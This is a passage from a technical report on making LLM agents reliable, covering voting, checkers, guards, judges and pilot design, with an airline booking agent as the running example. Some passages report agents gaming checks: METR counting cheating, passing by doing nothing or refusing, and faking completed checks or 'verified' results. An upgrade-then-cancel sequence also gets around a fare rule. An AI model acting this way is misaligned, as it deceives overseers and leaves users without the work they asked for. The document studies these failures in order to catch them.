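The best-known test of the rule is MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. It solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. In the puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

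The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the position of the disks, the previous move and a rule: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model had to give the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt.

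Before the full run, the researchers estimated the model's success rate on a random selection of steps. They concluded that k = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of completing the puzzle. By the formula, this requires a single sample to be right at least 99.6% of the time. In two runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step failed in both.

During the full run, MAKER discarded any response that exceeded 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and sampled another. Meyerson and colleagues call this *red-flagging*. The system made every move correctly, and most steps needed only the first three votes. A simpler rule that stops when any answer reaches three votes would have made the same decisions.

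Red-flagging helped mainly by reducing coincident errors. Short responses were wrong about once in 1,000, while those above 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten. Long responses were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate. If all steps had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. This happened on many more steps when the system accepted long responses and repaired bad formatting, and discarding those responses removed much of the excess. In one long response, the model treated a disk as free to move although another lay on top of it. It then found three candidates for the "only legal move" and went back and forth between them until it reached the token limit.

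Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. Two wrong answers competed with the right one, and the printed examples of both contain the same mistake. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in both examples the model read one list from the wrong end. It thought disk 14 was on top of a peg where the top disk was actually disk 2, and moved disk 13 there. It then added disk 13 to the start of the list in one response and to the end in the other. MAKER compares the move and the resulting position together, so these counted as different answers. If it had compared only the moves, their votes would have been added together, and the right answer would have had stronger competition.

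A program could have rejected both wrong positions at this step with less computation than a vote, because each places a disk on a smaller one. MAKER's format check requires each of the 20 disks to appear exactly once in the new position, but it doesn't check the order of the disks.

The experiment shows that voting can make a model carry out a known procedure almost perfectly, but it doesn't test whether the model could find the procedure. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. In a first attempt to do without the supplied steps, they had agents vote on how to break up a multiplication as well as on the answers. This version multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got about 95% of six-digit multiplications right.

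### When voting settles on the wrong answer

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried the same method on a puzzle with less even steps. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers sit at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and the player swaps the two groups by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for n = 12. As with MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy, each call covered one move, and the harness stopped sampling for a move when one answer led by three votes.

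With OpenAI's o4-mini model, voting solved the puzzle in 76% of runs for n = 11 but only 16% for n = 12. The error rate was near zero on most steps but above 50% on a few, where the samples tended to give the same wrong answer. On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the model's error rate never exceeded 8% at any step, which explains why voting works there.

The model usually chose the right move and then wrote down the wrong board. When a checker joined a long row of the same colour, o4-mini tended to leave one out, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. These errors would be easy to detect, since the board must have 2n + 1 cells with n checkers of each colour. Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this check, but it would probably help a lot. Some samples are right even on a hard step, and the wrong boards described in the paper have the wrong length, so the check would reject them.

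Their own remedy, called LEAD, gets the model to approach the hard step from a different starting point.

1. Draw n separate predictions of the next move and board. If they all agree, accept them.
2. If they disagree, ask the model for the next eight steps from the current position, and also for eight steps from the position before it.
3. Discard any sequence that contradicts a move already made.
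4. Take the prediction for the undecided step from each remaining sequence and count it as a vote. Repeat until one answer leads by three.

The hardest step for GPT-5.2 at n = 15 shows why this helps. The step is hard mainly when a sequence begins there. The model got it right in 50% of those sequences, 74% of sequences that began one step earlier, and all of those that began two steps earlier.

LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate from 76% to 100% for n = 11 and from 16% to 56% for n = 12. For n = 13, its success rate was 76%, but this fell to 28% without the longer sequences and to 0% when they all began at the current position. LEAD used four to five times as many tokens as ordinary voting for n = 12 and n = 13.

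The hard steps mostly differed between models, so mixing models might also have helped, though Pushkin and Abbé didn't try it. For the airline agent, the decision about a round trip could be such a step. A similar remedy would be to start some samples before the lookup and have each predict which seats the customer would hold after its proposed action.

### What happens if the errors are assumed to be independent

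Patel and colleagues at Lyzr, which sells agent software, claim a much larger benefit from voting. Their Six Sigma Agent divides a business task into small actions, has several models carry out each one, and takes a vote. They report 3.4 defects per million actions, the "six sigma" standard in manufacturing, using models that are wrong 5% of the time.

The paper explicitly assumes that errors are independent and that models don't tend to make the same mistake. If the chance of an error is p, the chance that most of n samples are wrong is then

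P_ind = Σ (n choose j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), summed over all j above n/2.

According to an appendix, the defect rates are calculated from this formula, so they are predictions, not counts of observed errors. For five samples, the formula gives the paper's reported rate of 0.116%. For 13 samples, it gives about 1 defect per million, but the paper reports 3.4, which appears to be the industry target rather than a calculated result.

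Patel and colleagues also give a formula for correlated errors. If errors have correlation ρ, it puts the error rate after voting at no more than

(1 − ρ)P_ind + ρp.

They estimate a correlation of ρ = 0.08 for models from different companies. With p = 0.05, the limit is about 4,000 defects per million, more than 1,000 times the headline figure of 3.4. By their equation, reaching 3.4 with 13 samples requires a correlation of at most about 0.00005, although they say the system could tolerate 0.99.

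The stopping rule is also a problem. The system starts with five samples and draws more only if fewer than 60% agree. With two possible answers, at least three of the five always agree, so the system would never get to 13 samples. This threshold is inconsistent with the paper's examples, which describe extra samples after a 3–2 split.

### How finely to divide a task

Both puzzles come with obvious steps, but most business tasks can be divided in several ways. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) compared four ways of dividing the work of determining value-added tax on 40 invented international sales. Each sale requires five decisions: what kind of product it is, which country's rules apply, what the rate is, whether the sale is exempt, and whether the seller or the customer must pay the tax to the government. The four configurations used the same model,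 tools and checks but split the decisions among different numbers of agents. Each configuration handled every sale five times, without voting.

| Agents | Accuracy | Incorrect runs | First error in choosing the country | First error in the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 56 | 23 | 33 |
| 2 | 83% | 34 | 0 | 19 |
| 3 | 83% | 34 | 7 | 17 |
| 5 | 77% | 46 | 6 | 39 |

A single agent often chose the wrong country. With five agents this error became rare, but the last agent had to combine four records that it hadn't produced. Most failures then occurred at that step. The best results came from separating the early decisions from the later ones that use them.

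The differences are suggestive at most. None of the four main comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the 95% interval for the gap between two agents and five ran from −0.5 to +12.5 percentage points. Santos estimates that confirming effects of this size would take about 90 cases.

Replacing one of the intermediate records with a false one in the correct format had a clearer effect. Accuracy fell from 83% to 34.5% with two or three agents, and from 72% to 40.5% with one. About 90% of these runs still passed the checks, because agents treated a record that had passed as fact. Dividing a task into steps therefore makes it possible to vote on intermediate results, but it also allows a wrong result to become the starting point for every later step.

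The study also suggests an alternative to finer division, which is to draw several complete attempts and keep one that passes the checks. When Santos made the single agent's first call time out, the system restarted the whole calculation, and accuracy rose to 88%, the highest in the study. These runs used 2.9 times as many tokens as usual. Santos attributes the gain to having several checked attempts to choose from. The finding was unplanned and needs its own test.

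For the airline, these results support splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the agent collects the bookings, fares and insurance details, and a program checks them against the database. In the second, the agent uses all of those facts to decide what to do, and the harness takes a vote among the sampled decisions.

### Choosing among whole trajectories

Voting takes much more computation when each vote covers many steps, because two samples match only if every step matches. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that, if each step is correct with probability p, votes that cover m steps multiply the computation per step by roughly 1/p^(m−1). With p = 0.99, this factor is 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000. Agents that use a computer can also complete the same task by different routes, so even successful runs may not match. If an agent makes 30 decisions and takes its usual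 action 90% of the time, only about 4% of its runs follow the usual route throughout.

The harness can compare the final result of each run and ignore the steps that led to it. For airline runs, it would compare the final databases, leaving out details such as timestamps. For code, it can run every program on the same inputs and vote on the outputs. This doesn't work for a task such as making a presentation, where no two results will be identical, so a model has to judge which attempt is best.

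*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* shortens the attempts to make them easier to compare. Each attempt is a long series of screenshots and actions. A model looks at the screen before and after each action and describes what changed, and these descriptions form a short account of the attempt. A second model reads all the accounts together and picks one attempt. The quality of the choice depends on the accounts, because the second model can't consider an error that the first one left out.

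Other systems differ mainly in what they show the judge:

- *ReasoningBank* (2025) puts all the trajectories in one prompt and asks the model that produced them to choose. That model may find its own usual mistake convincing, as with the self-review baseline in Soteria's experiments.
- *ReGE* (2026) asks a judge which attempt is most likely to be correct from beginning to end, without telling it which ones succeeded. A new agent then receives the chosen attempt as guidance, with an instruction to verify it along the way. If the judge fails to name a valid attempt in up to eight tries, the system takes the first one.
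- *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two plans at a time and asks the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts conflict, the result is a tie. This protects against a judge that favours whichever plan comes first.

A judge should do better than a random choice among the same attempts. Suppose single attempts succeed 60% of the time and at least one of five succeeds 80% of the time. If the judge's choices succeed 70% of the time, the judge achieves half of the possible gain. If they succeed only 60% of the time, the airline would do just as well with one attempt.

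Complete attempts also need separate copies of the environment. Santos ran every attempt in a clean process with no shared data. For a coding agent, each attempt can work on its own copy of the code, and the developer keeps the changes from the chosen one. The airline can give each attempt a copy of its database, but the harness then has to repeat the chosen attempt's changes on the live system. A seat may have sold or a fare changed in the meantime, so the harness should check every precondition again before each call. The copies must also block emails and payments, which would otherwise reach real customers.

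### Using the vote margin to abstain

The agent can also use the votes to decide when to stop and hand the request to a person. If every request had the same p, the chance that the leading answer is correct would depend only on its lead. With two answers and p = 0.70, an answer that is three votes ahead is correct 93% of the time, whether the score is 3–0 or 10–7. But when requests differ in difficulty, taking more votes to reach the same lead suggests that the request is hard. The table shows the chance that the leading answer is correct for the earlier mixture, in which half of the requests have θ = 0.95 and half have θ = 0.45.

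| Score when one answer first leads by three | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|
| 3–0 | 85% |
| 4–1 | 61% |
| 5–2 | 42% |
| 10–7 | 35% |

The lead-by-k rule should therefore limit the number of votes. If the harness reaches the limit without a decision, it should abstain, because more votes will mostly produce confident mistakes.

Requiring a unanimous vote makes the agent more accurate but leaves more requests for staff. In the same mixture, three votes are unanimous for 56% of requests, and the unanimous answer is right 85% of the time. With nine votes, those figures are 32% and 99%. If a wrong cancellation costs the airline 40 times what a right one saves, as in the earlier example, the agent should act only when it is at least 97.6% likely to be right, so three unanimous votes aren't enough but nine are.

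Patel and colleagues used disagreement in this way. In one example, five samples split 3–2 on whether a security problem was "critical" or "high". Four more samples made it 6–3, and the split prompted a human review even though the system had reached a decision. Votes were contested on 8% of actions in financial documents and 14% in contracts, which many companies could manage to review. Labelled cases are needed to find out whether contested votes are wrong more often. With enough of them, the airline could use the share of votes as the score in the conformal method described earlier and set the threshold from data.

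Unanimity gives no protection when nearly all the samples make the same mistake. Suppose 5% of the airline's requests are round trips with θ = 0.05, and the rest are the same mixture as before. All nine votes will agree on the wrong answer for 63% of the round trips. The accuracy of unanimous votes falls from 99% to 90%, and round trips account for almost all of the errors.

Pushkin and Abbé had the same problem at the largest puzzle sizes. LEAD accepts a step immediately if all its first samples agree, and GPT-5.2's first 17 samples agreed on wrong boards too often for the method to work, so the researchers raised the number to 70. If 95% of samples give the same wrong board, the chance that all of them agree on it is 42% with 17 samples and 3% with 70. With more samples, any disagreement is more likely to show up, so more steps go to the slower procedure. In the GPT-5.2 runs at n = 17,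 LEAD used about 43.5 million tokens per solution, five times as many as at n = 16.

A cheaper option for round trips is the airline's earlier rule protecting the Friday flight, which removes the common wrong answer before the vote.

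## Errors that pass every check

A cancellation can satisfy every declared rule and receive a unanimous vote, yet still be wrong. Most improvements to a checker make it check its existing rules more thoroughly, so they don't catch this kind of error.

### What filtering leaves behind

Suppose the airline's agent proposes 1,000 actions. Of these, 800 are correct, 180 break a declared rule, and 20 are hidden errors, which no rule covers. The checker stops 95% of the rule violations and accepts everything else, so 829 actions go through, including 9 violations and all 20 hidden errors. Filtering cuts the error rate from 20% to 3.5%, but hidden errors rise from 10% of all errors to 69%. A perfect checker for the same rules would lower the error rate to 2.4%, and every remaining error would be hidden.

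Because of this selection effect, a clean log is weak evidence. By Bayes' rule, a log without alarms multiplies the odds that hidden errors exist by

P(no alarm | hidden errors) / P(no alarm | no hidden errors).

Hidden errors don't set off alarms, so the two probabilities are equal and the odds stay the same.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a guard on 16 operations that agents perform on computer systems, such as restarting jobs and deleting files. The guard allowed no unsafe changes in 3,520 scripted decisions covering the declared conditions. They then tested five hazards outside those conditions, 20 times each, and the guard allowed all 100 unsafe changes. Because they chose hazards that the rules didn't cover, the result doesn't show how common such hazards are. It does show that a guard can pass every test of its declared conditions and still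 allow unsafe changes outside them.

Test sets have the same limitation. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), LLM judges estimated that the airline tasks in τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench, challenge only 31% to 46% of the policy's items. A perfect score on those tasks is therefore little evidence that an agent follows the other items.

To find hidden errors, the airline has to review a random sample of *accepted* actions. The reviewers must be able to find out what the customer wanted. If all 300 actions in a sample are right, the airline can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted actions are wrong.

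### A goal that every sample misreads

Every sample may wrongly assume that the customer would accept a rebooked Friday seat. The checker's goal relies on the same assumption, so the outcome passes. The error shows up when customers call to restore bookings that the agent has just changed. If the complaints concern one kind of request and the votes on it were unanimous, the samples probably shared a misreading. Asking the customer about the consequences before changing the booking would catch it.

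A misreading can also occur when one agent passes a task to others. In ten of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a managing agent gave its team a garbled task or a different one, so the agents doing the work never received the user's real question. Sampling those agents more times would only have produced more answers to the wrong question. A checker could catch this error by comparing the team's task with the user's original message rather than with the manager's summary.

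### A rule that nobody wrote

Suppose the Tuesday booking also includes a seat for the customer's colleague. The fare allows cancellation, the customer has agreed, and the Friday flight is in another booking. The call to cancel the Tuesday booking satisfies every rule, but it also cancels the colleague's seat.

An error of this kind makes a change that appears in neither the request nor the confirmation. The airline can list what the action is allowed to change (the customer's Tuesday seat and the refund for it) and treat any other change as a violation. This is more general than adding a rule about other passengers, since there will always be another case that nobody foresaw. The harness has the information that the tool cancels the whole booking, so it can apply this test before the call.

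Sometimes a rule exists, but the facts needed to apply it are unavailable. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that the user approves and that seem appropriate to the model, but break company policy because of facts missing from the model's context. For example, the airline's fraud team may have frozen a booking in a system that the agent can't read. Adding the rule to the checker helps only if the checker can read that system.

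### A permitted action on the wrong booking

If the customer has refundable flights on two different Tuesdays, the agent may cancel the wrong one without breaking any rules, because both bookings qualify for cancellation. Asking the customer to confirm may not prevent the mistake, because "Shall I cancel your Tuesday flight?" could refer to either booking.

A program can detect the risk by counting the active bookings that match the customer's words. If more than one matches, the agent should ask which one the customer means. The confirmation should also show the date, route and flight number from the database.

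### Stale and false data

A checker that reads this morning's copy of the database may approve a cancellation even though the customer moved the Friday flight into the same booking at noon. The rule is right and the program evaluates it correctly, but the data is out of date. The warning sign is the age of the record, so the harness should store a time and source with every fact and reread the important ones from the system of record.

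False data can come from the agent itself. Many databases give each record a version number, which goes up with every change. A guard can refuse a call if the current number differs from the one the agent read. Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of supplying that number, using 3,456 proposals from three small models. When the guard took the number from the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. One model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. The guard let the call through whenever that wrong number matched the record's current one. When the harness recorded the number itself, no unsafe changes got through.

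An agent can also skip a required lookup and be right by luck, but the same omission could cause a wrong cancellation on the next request. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined runs that ended in the correct state. A standard agent had skipped at least one lookup required by the policy before 25.4% of its changes in the airline runs and 47.6% in the retail runs. A check on the final state passes all of these changes, but a rule about the order of calls would catch them.

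### A change between the check and the action

Data that was correct when an agent read it can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls this problem *time of check to time of use*, a term from computer security. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), which studies agents that use web browsers, the gap between reading and acting arises because the page keeps changing while the model works out its next action. In the airline example, the gap may last several minutes if the agent has to wait for the customer to say yes. In that time, a colleague at the call centre could combine the Tuesday and Friday flights in one booking.

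If the log records times, the problem is visible there, because the booking's last change falls between the check and the call. To prevent it, the database has to test a condition in the same operation that makes the agent's change. Zheng and colleagues compared three such conditions by changing the data at the worst possible moment. Some of their changes made the action unsafe, while others, such as a new entry in an audit field, were harmless.

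| Condition at the moment of the change | Unsafe actions, as a share of all decisions | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| This record has not changed | 0% | 80% |
| The action's preconditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

For the airline, the third condition would block a cancellation because someone had updated the customer's meal preference. The fourth would check only that the fare still allows cancellation and that the Friday flight is still in another booking. The fourth condition got a perfect score partly because the experiment counted a change as harmless if the preconditions still held. The score also depends on having the right preconditions, and this was the guard that allowed all five undeclared hazards.

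In a second test, changes arrived at random while the program paused to imitate a model's thinking time. Acting without a new check was unsafe in 66% of attempts in one of the busiest settings. A separate check just before the action reduced the unsafe rate to 0.2% or less in every setting, because most of the delay comes before that check. So an airline whose database can't combine the check and the change in one operation would still gain a lot from checking just before the change.

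Conditions that involve several records are harder to enforce. In one experiment, the agent could delete a file only if no job referred to it. A check in the delete command caught references already in the database but missed all 100 that another program was still adding. The researchers fixed this by making both programs acquire the same lock first.

A guard's message affects what the agent does next. Small models repeated the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when they received only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 1.6% when they received the condition that had failed and its current value.

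### A call with an unknown outcome

A refund request may time out after the airline's system has paid. If the agent sends the request again, the customer gets two refunds. The postcondition "the booking is cancelled and the customer has a refund" is still true, so the check passes. The sign of this error is a second payment for the same decision.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a remedy called verify-before-retry. A call is *atomic* if the reply always reflects what happened. They list four ways in which real calls fall short:

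- The reply times out after the system has received the request.
- The change takes effect but doesn't show up in lookups immediately.
- Only part of the change takes effect.
- Somebody else has changed the record since the agent read it.

A software wrapper around each tool sends each call with an idempotency key. If the outcome is unclear, the wrapper waits and checks whether the postcondition holds. If it does, the wrapper reports success, and if not, it repeats the call with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again.

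The wrapper was tested in a simulator with Gemini Flash-Lite. The agent had to either record an invoice or activate a customer's account, which included sending one welcome message. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after dispatch. Each figure comes from 25 runs, without the wrapper and then with it.

| Task | Fault level | Runs that succeeded | Runs with a duplicated action |
|---|---|---|---|
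| Activate account | Low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% |
| Activate account | Medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% |
| Activate account | High | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% |

Duplicates fell in every setting, and four of the six reductions were statistically significant. But the baseline was weak because its agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. A capable agent may check without being told, as the frontier models in Li's experiments did.

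Checking seems to matter more than retrying. In a separate run on the account task, the agent succeeded about 58% of the time when it always retried, 80% when it checked but never retried, and 72% with the full wrapper. Duplicates occurred in about 42%, 20% and 28% of runs, respectively. A retry gives the faults another chance to occur, and a lookup that returns old data can trigger an unnecessary retry. For a refund, the airline should check several times and then ask a member of staff.

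In the paper's results, every account run with the wrapper at the highest fault level counted as a success, yet 20% of them duplicated an action. The formal postcondition covers the account's status and activation time but not the number of welcome messages. The airline should check that there is *exactly* one refund.

### Steps that are harmful only together

In one *Soteria* run, an agent upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it. The policy allows upgrades and lets customers cancel business tickets, so a checker that examines each call separately approves both. Together, the two calls get around the rule against cancelling cheap tickets.

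A program can look for such workarounds by checking whether the later call would have passed without the earlier one. If the cancellation depends on an upgrade made a minute before, the harness should stop and refer the case to a person. The airline could instead base the fare rule on the ticket the customer held when the conversation began.

Before a checker can enforce a rule against the upgrade, the airline has to decide whether it objects to it. *Soteria* counts the upgrade as a violation, but the benchmark gave the run full credit. The benchmark does so only when the final database matches the expected one, so the task's author apparently considered the workaround correct. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven of the 50 airline tasks in which the policy allows more than one answer. τ³-bench revised all seven tasks but not the policy. Two of them depend on the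 same clause, yet the revision permits a workaround in one and refuses it in the other, so a checker that applies the clause consistently can't match both.

Using a model to judge the whole trajectory is not a reliable alternative. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) analysed 1,091 errors by a small model trained to detect policy violations, and 90.3% of them were missed violations. The error rate was higher on trajectories longer than nine steps, possibly because the model had to track more conditions at once.

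### A mistake shared by the agent and its checker

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a Tuesday flight, and one model writes both the code that finds the flight and the code that checks the choice. Both take the date from the departure time in the database, which is in Universal Time. Both therefore treat a flight that leaves Los Angeles at 9 p.m. on Monday as a Tuesday flight. The agent cancels this flight by mistake, and the check passes because it uses the same wrong date.

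Agreement between two programs is little evidence that they are right when both can go wrong in the same way, as with the circumcircle mistake. One sign of shared errors is that the checker almost never disagrees with the agent but fails on cases people worked out by hand. The airline should have someone who hasn't seen the agent's code write the checker from the policy, and test it on such cases.

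Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, points out that a model can't flag an error it doesn't detect. He had Claude Opus 4.8 work on a problem in economic theory, first with only strict instructions for checking its own proofs, and then with a model from another company that tried to refute its claims. The second setup caught three false claims. The evidence comes from a single problem, in a draft whose mathematics Koren describes as unverified, so it shows only that a second model can help.

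Changing the judge doesn't always solve the problem. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 airline and retail conversations and had GPT-4.1-mini judge them. The same model had been the agent in half of them. Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations by hand and confirmed 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as a cancellation that the policy ruled out. The judge passed all 11. It still passed all 11 when given the policy, and ten when given the full transcript. When asked twice, it gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations, so repeating the question wouldn't have helped either.

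The strongest judge in the study passed six of the 11. When given the policy document, it caught all of them but also failed most of the correct conversations. The study didn't test whether sharing a model caused the errors, but these results suggest that at least part of the difficulty is in judging from a transcript whether the policy was followed.

A simple program caught all 11 forbidden changes by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. It was almost certain to catch them, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task didn't call for one. The program also needs the right answer in advance, and it would pass a cancellation of the wrong Tuesday flight. For the airline, a program that applies the fare rule to the booking record can supply much of the missing information.

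### Passing the check without doing the task

The airline's agent could satisfy "no seat on Tuesday and a seat on Friday" by moving the customer's Tuesday booking to Wednesday, which would leave them with a flight they don't want. The check would still pass because it tests a consequence of the request rather than the request itself. A tool call that doesn't match the request is a warning sign, and comparing the whole database with the expected state would catch the error.

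Agents do exploit such gaps. When METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, measured the length of software tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on whether METR counted the model's cheating as failure or success. The airline should therefore keep some checks out of the agent's prompts and error messages, and compare the pass rates on visible and hidden checks.

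An agent can also pass by doing nothing. If it refuses every request, it never breaks a rule about cancellations, and the final database is correct for the requests it should refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that stops immediately scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes five of the 115 retail tasks. An agent that scores 50% on the airline tasks may therefore be only 12 points better than one that does nothing.

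Training can teach an agent to avoid making changes, even when a task requires them. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trained an airline agent to prefer some trajectories over others. The bad examples mostly contained database changes, which many tasks require. The trained agent made no changes in 60 simulated conversations but still scored 31.7%.

The airline can't detect the problem from the success rate alone, but it can from the number of changes. It should report results separately for requests that need a change, and track how often the agent refuses or hands over to staff. An agent that only waits would also fail a rule that some useful outcome must eventually occur, which can be written with the temporal logic operator F.

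### Correct work refused

A checker can be too strict. If an airline's checker accepts only the word "yes" as consent, it will refuse a cancellation when the customer writes "go ahead". In the log, this looks like a prevented error, so a high number of refusals can seem reassuring. If staff later carry out the same action by hand, that is a sign the refusal was wrong. Reviewing a random sample of refusals would show which rules are too strict.

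In Im's study, a model acting as a gate received a summary of the evidence before each change. In the conversations that Im traced, the summary left out facts such as the status of an order and whether the customer had proved their identity, so the gate refused valid requests. The gates didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes either. Logging the exact input behind each refusal makes such omissions easy to find.

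An audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects, found many over-strict checks. An agent receives a description of a bug and has to fix it, and hidden tests decide whether it succeeded. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks:

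- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix without that function failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

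The 59.4% applies only to difficult tasks and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full set. Because the engineers reviewed only tasks that a model kept failing, they were better placed to find tests that reject correct programs than tests that accept wrong ones, which are more likely among tasks the model passes.

Over-strict tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, so a model that understood the problem but didn't know about the parameter would have failed. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

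OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of their tests are too strict, and others are too weak and accept incomplete fixes, so a checker can have a high α and a high β at once. Engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%.

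### Which controls reach the errors

Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs offers some evidence on where to add checks. In 42% of the runs, the first error was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In 26%, an agent invented a fact or claimed to have run a check it hadn't, and in 11% it misread or ignored a result. For each run, the annotating model labeled which controls could have detected the error and acted on it.

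| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% | 11 runs |
| A task contract, fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% | 14 runs |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |

Nobody reran the agents with these controls, so the percentages estimate what each control could have reached, not what it would have prevented. The figure for the judge is probably the most optimistic. Im's judges had the transcripts and still passed most of the forbidden changes. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

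An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response completely removed the false belief or faulty plan behind it. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the belief. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough to correct the error in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error even after being returned to an earlier state.

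Some errors didn't come from an agent. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter ended the run, and in 25 of those the harness printed a final answer that no agent had produced. This count comes from a text search, so it doesn't depend on the annotating model's judgement. The airline's harness should treat a crash as an abstention.

The study covers question answering and programming in closed test environments, so it provides little evidence about refunds or bookings that change during a conversation. But requiring a source for every stored fact, which was most often the most direct control, suits the airline well because a program can compare the agent's notes with the database records without judging the conversation.

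## Setting the sample budget and testing the whole system

The airline can work out in advance how much sampling, checking and voting will help if it knows the agent's success rate θ on each request, the correlation ρ across requests, and the checker's error rates α and β. These depend on the airline's own requests, rules and model, so it can't take them from published benchmarks. It has to measure them in a pilot by running the agent on logged requests with a copy of the database.

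### Designing the pilot

Suppose the airline has a budget of 1,600 runs. The table shows how precisely three designs measure the average success rate when that rate is 70% and ρ = 0.30.

| Requests | Runs of each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1 | 1.1 points |
| 200 | 8 | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 32 | 3.7 points |

Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, adding new requests improves the estimate of the average more than repeating requests does. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves the same for variants of coding tasks. But running each request only once can't show how θ differs between requests, so it gives no estimate of ρ or of a vote's effect. Running 200 requests eight times each is a reasonable compromise. It measures ρ with a standard error of about 0.03, the precision Mustahsan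 and colleagues recommend.

They also suggest running each hard, open-ended task at least 32 times. With GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA tasks, their estimate of ρ fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Much of this fall probably comes from their formula, which counts the random noise in each task's average as a difference between tasks. The formula given earlier for ρ subtracts that noise, so it should need fewer runs.

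Eight runs give only a rough value of θ for a single request. An agent that succeeds eight times out of eight may still fail on the ninth. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, deals with this by combining each task's own results with the pattern across all tasks. He assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If a request has c successes in n runs, the combined estimate is

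θ ≈ (c + a) / (n + a + b), where a = μ(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − μ)(1/ρ − 1).

With μ = 0.70 and ρ = 0.30, eight successes out of eight give an estimate of 93%, and none out of eight gives 16%. The 16% estimate may be too high, because there are some tasks an agent cannot solve. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. Iyengar's method can allow for a separate group of tasks that the model never solves.

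To estimate α and β, people have to hand-label some outputs that the checker accepted and some that it rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 1,160 of the 1,600 outputs, and staff label 200 of the accepted outputs and 200 of the rejected ones.

| Checker's verdict | Outputs | Correct among the 200 labelled | Estimated correct | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,160 | 183 | 1,061 | 99 |
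| Rejected | 440 | 25 | 55 | 385 |

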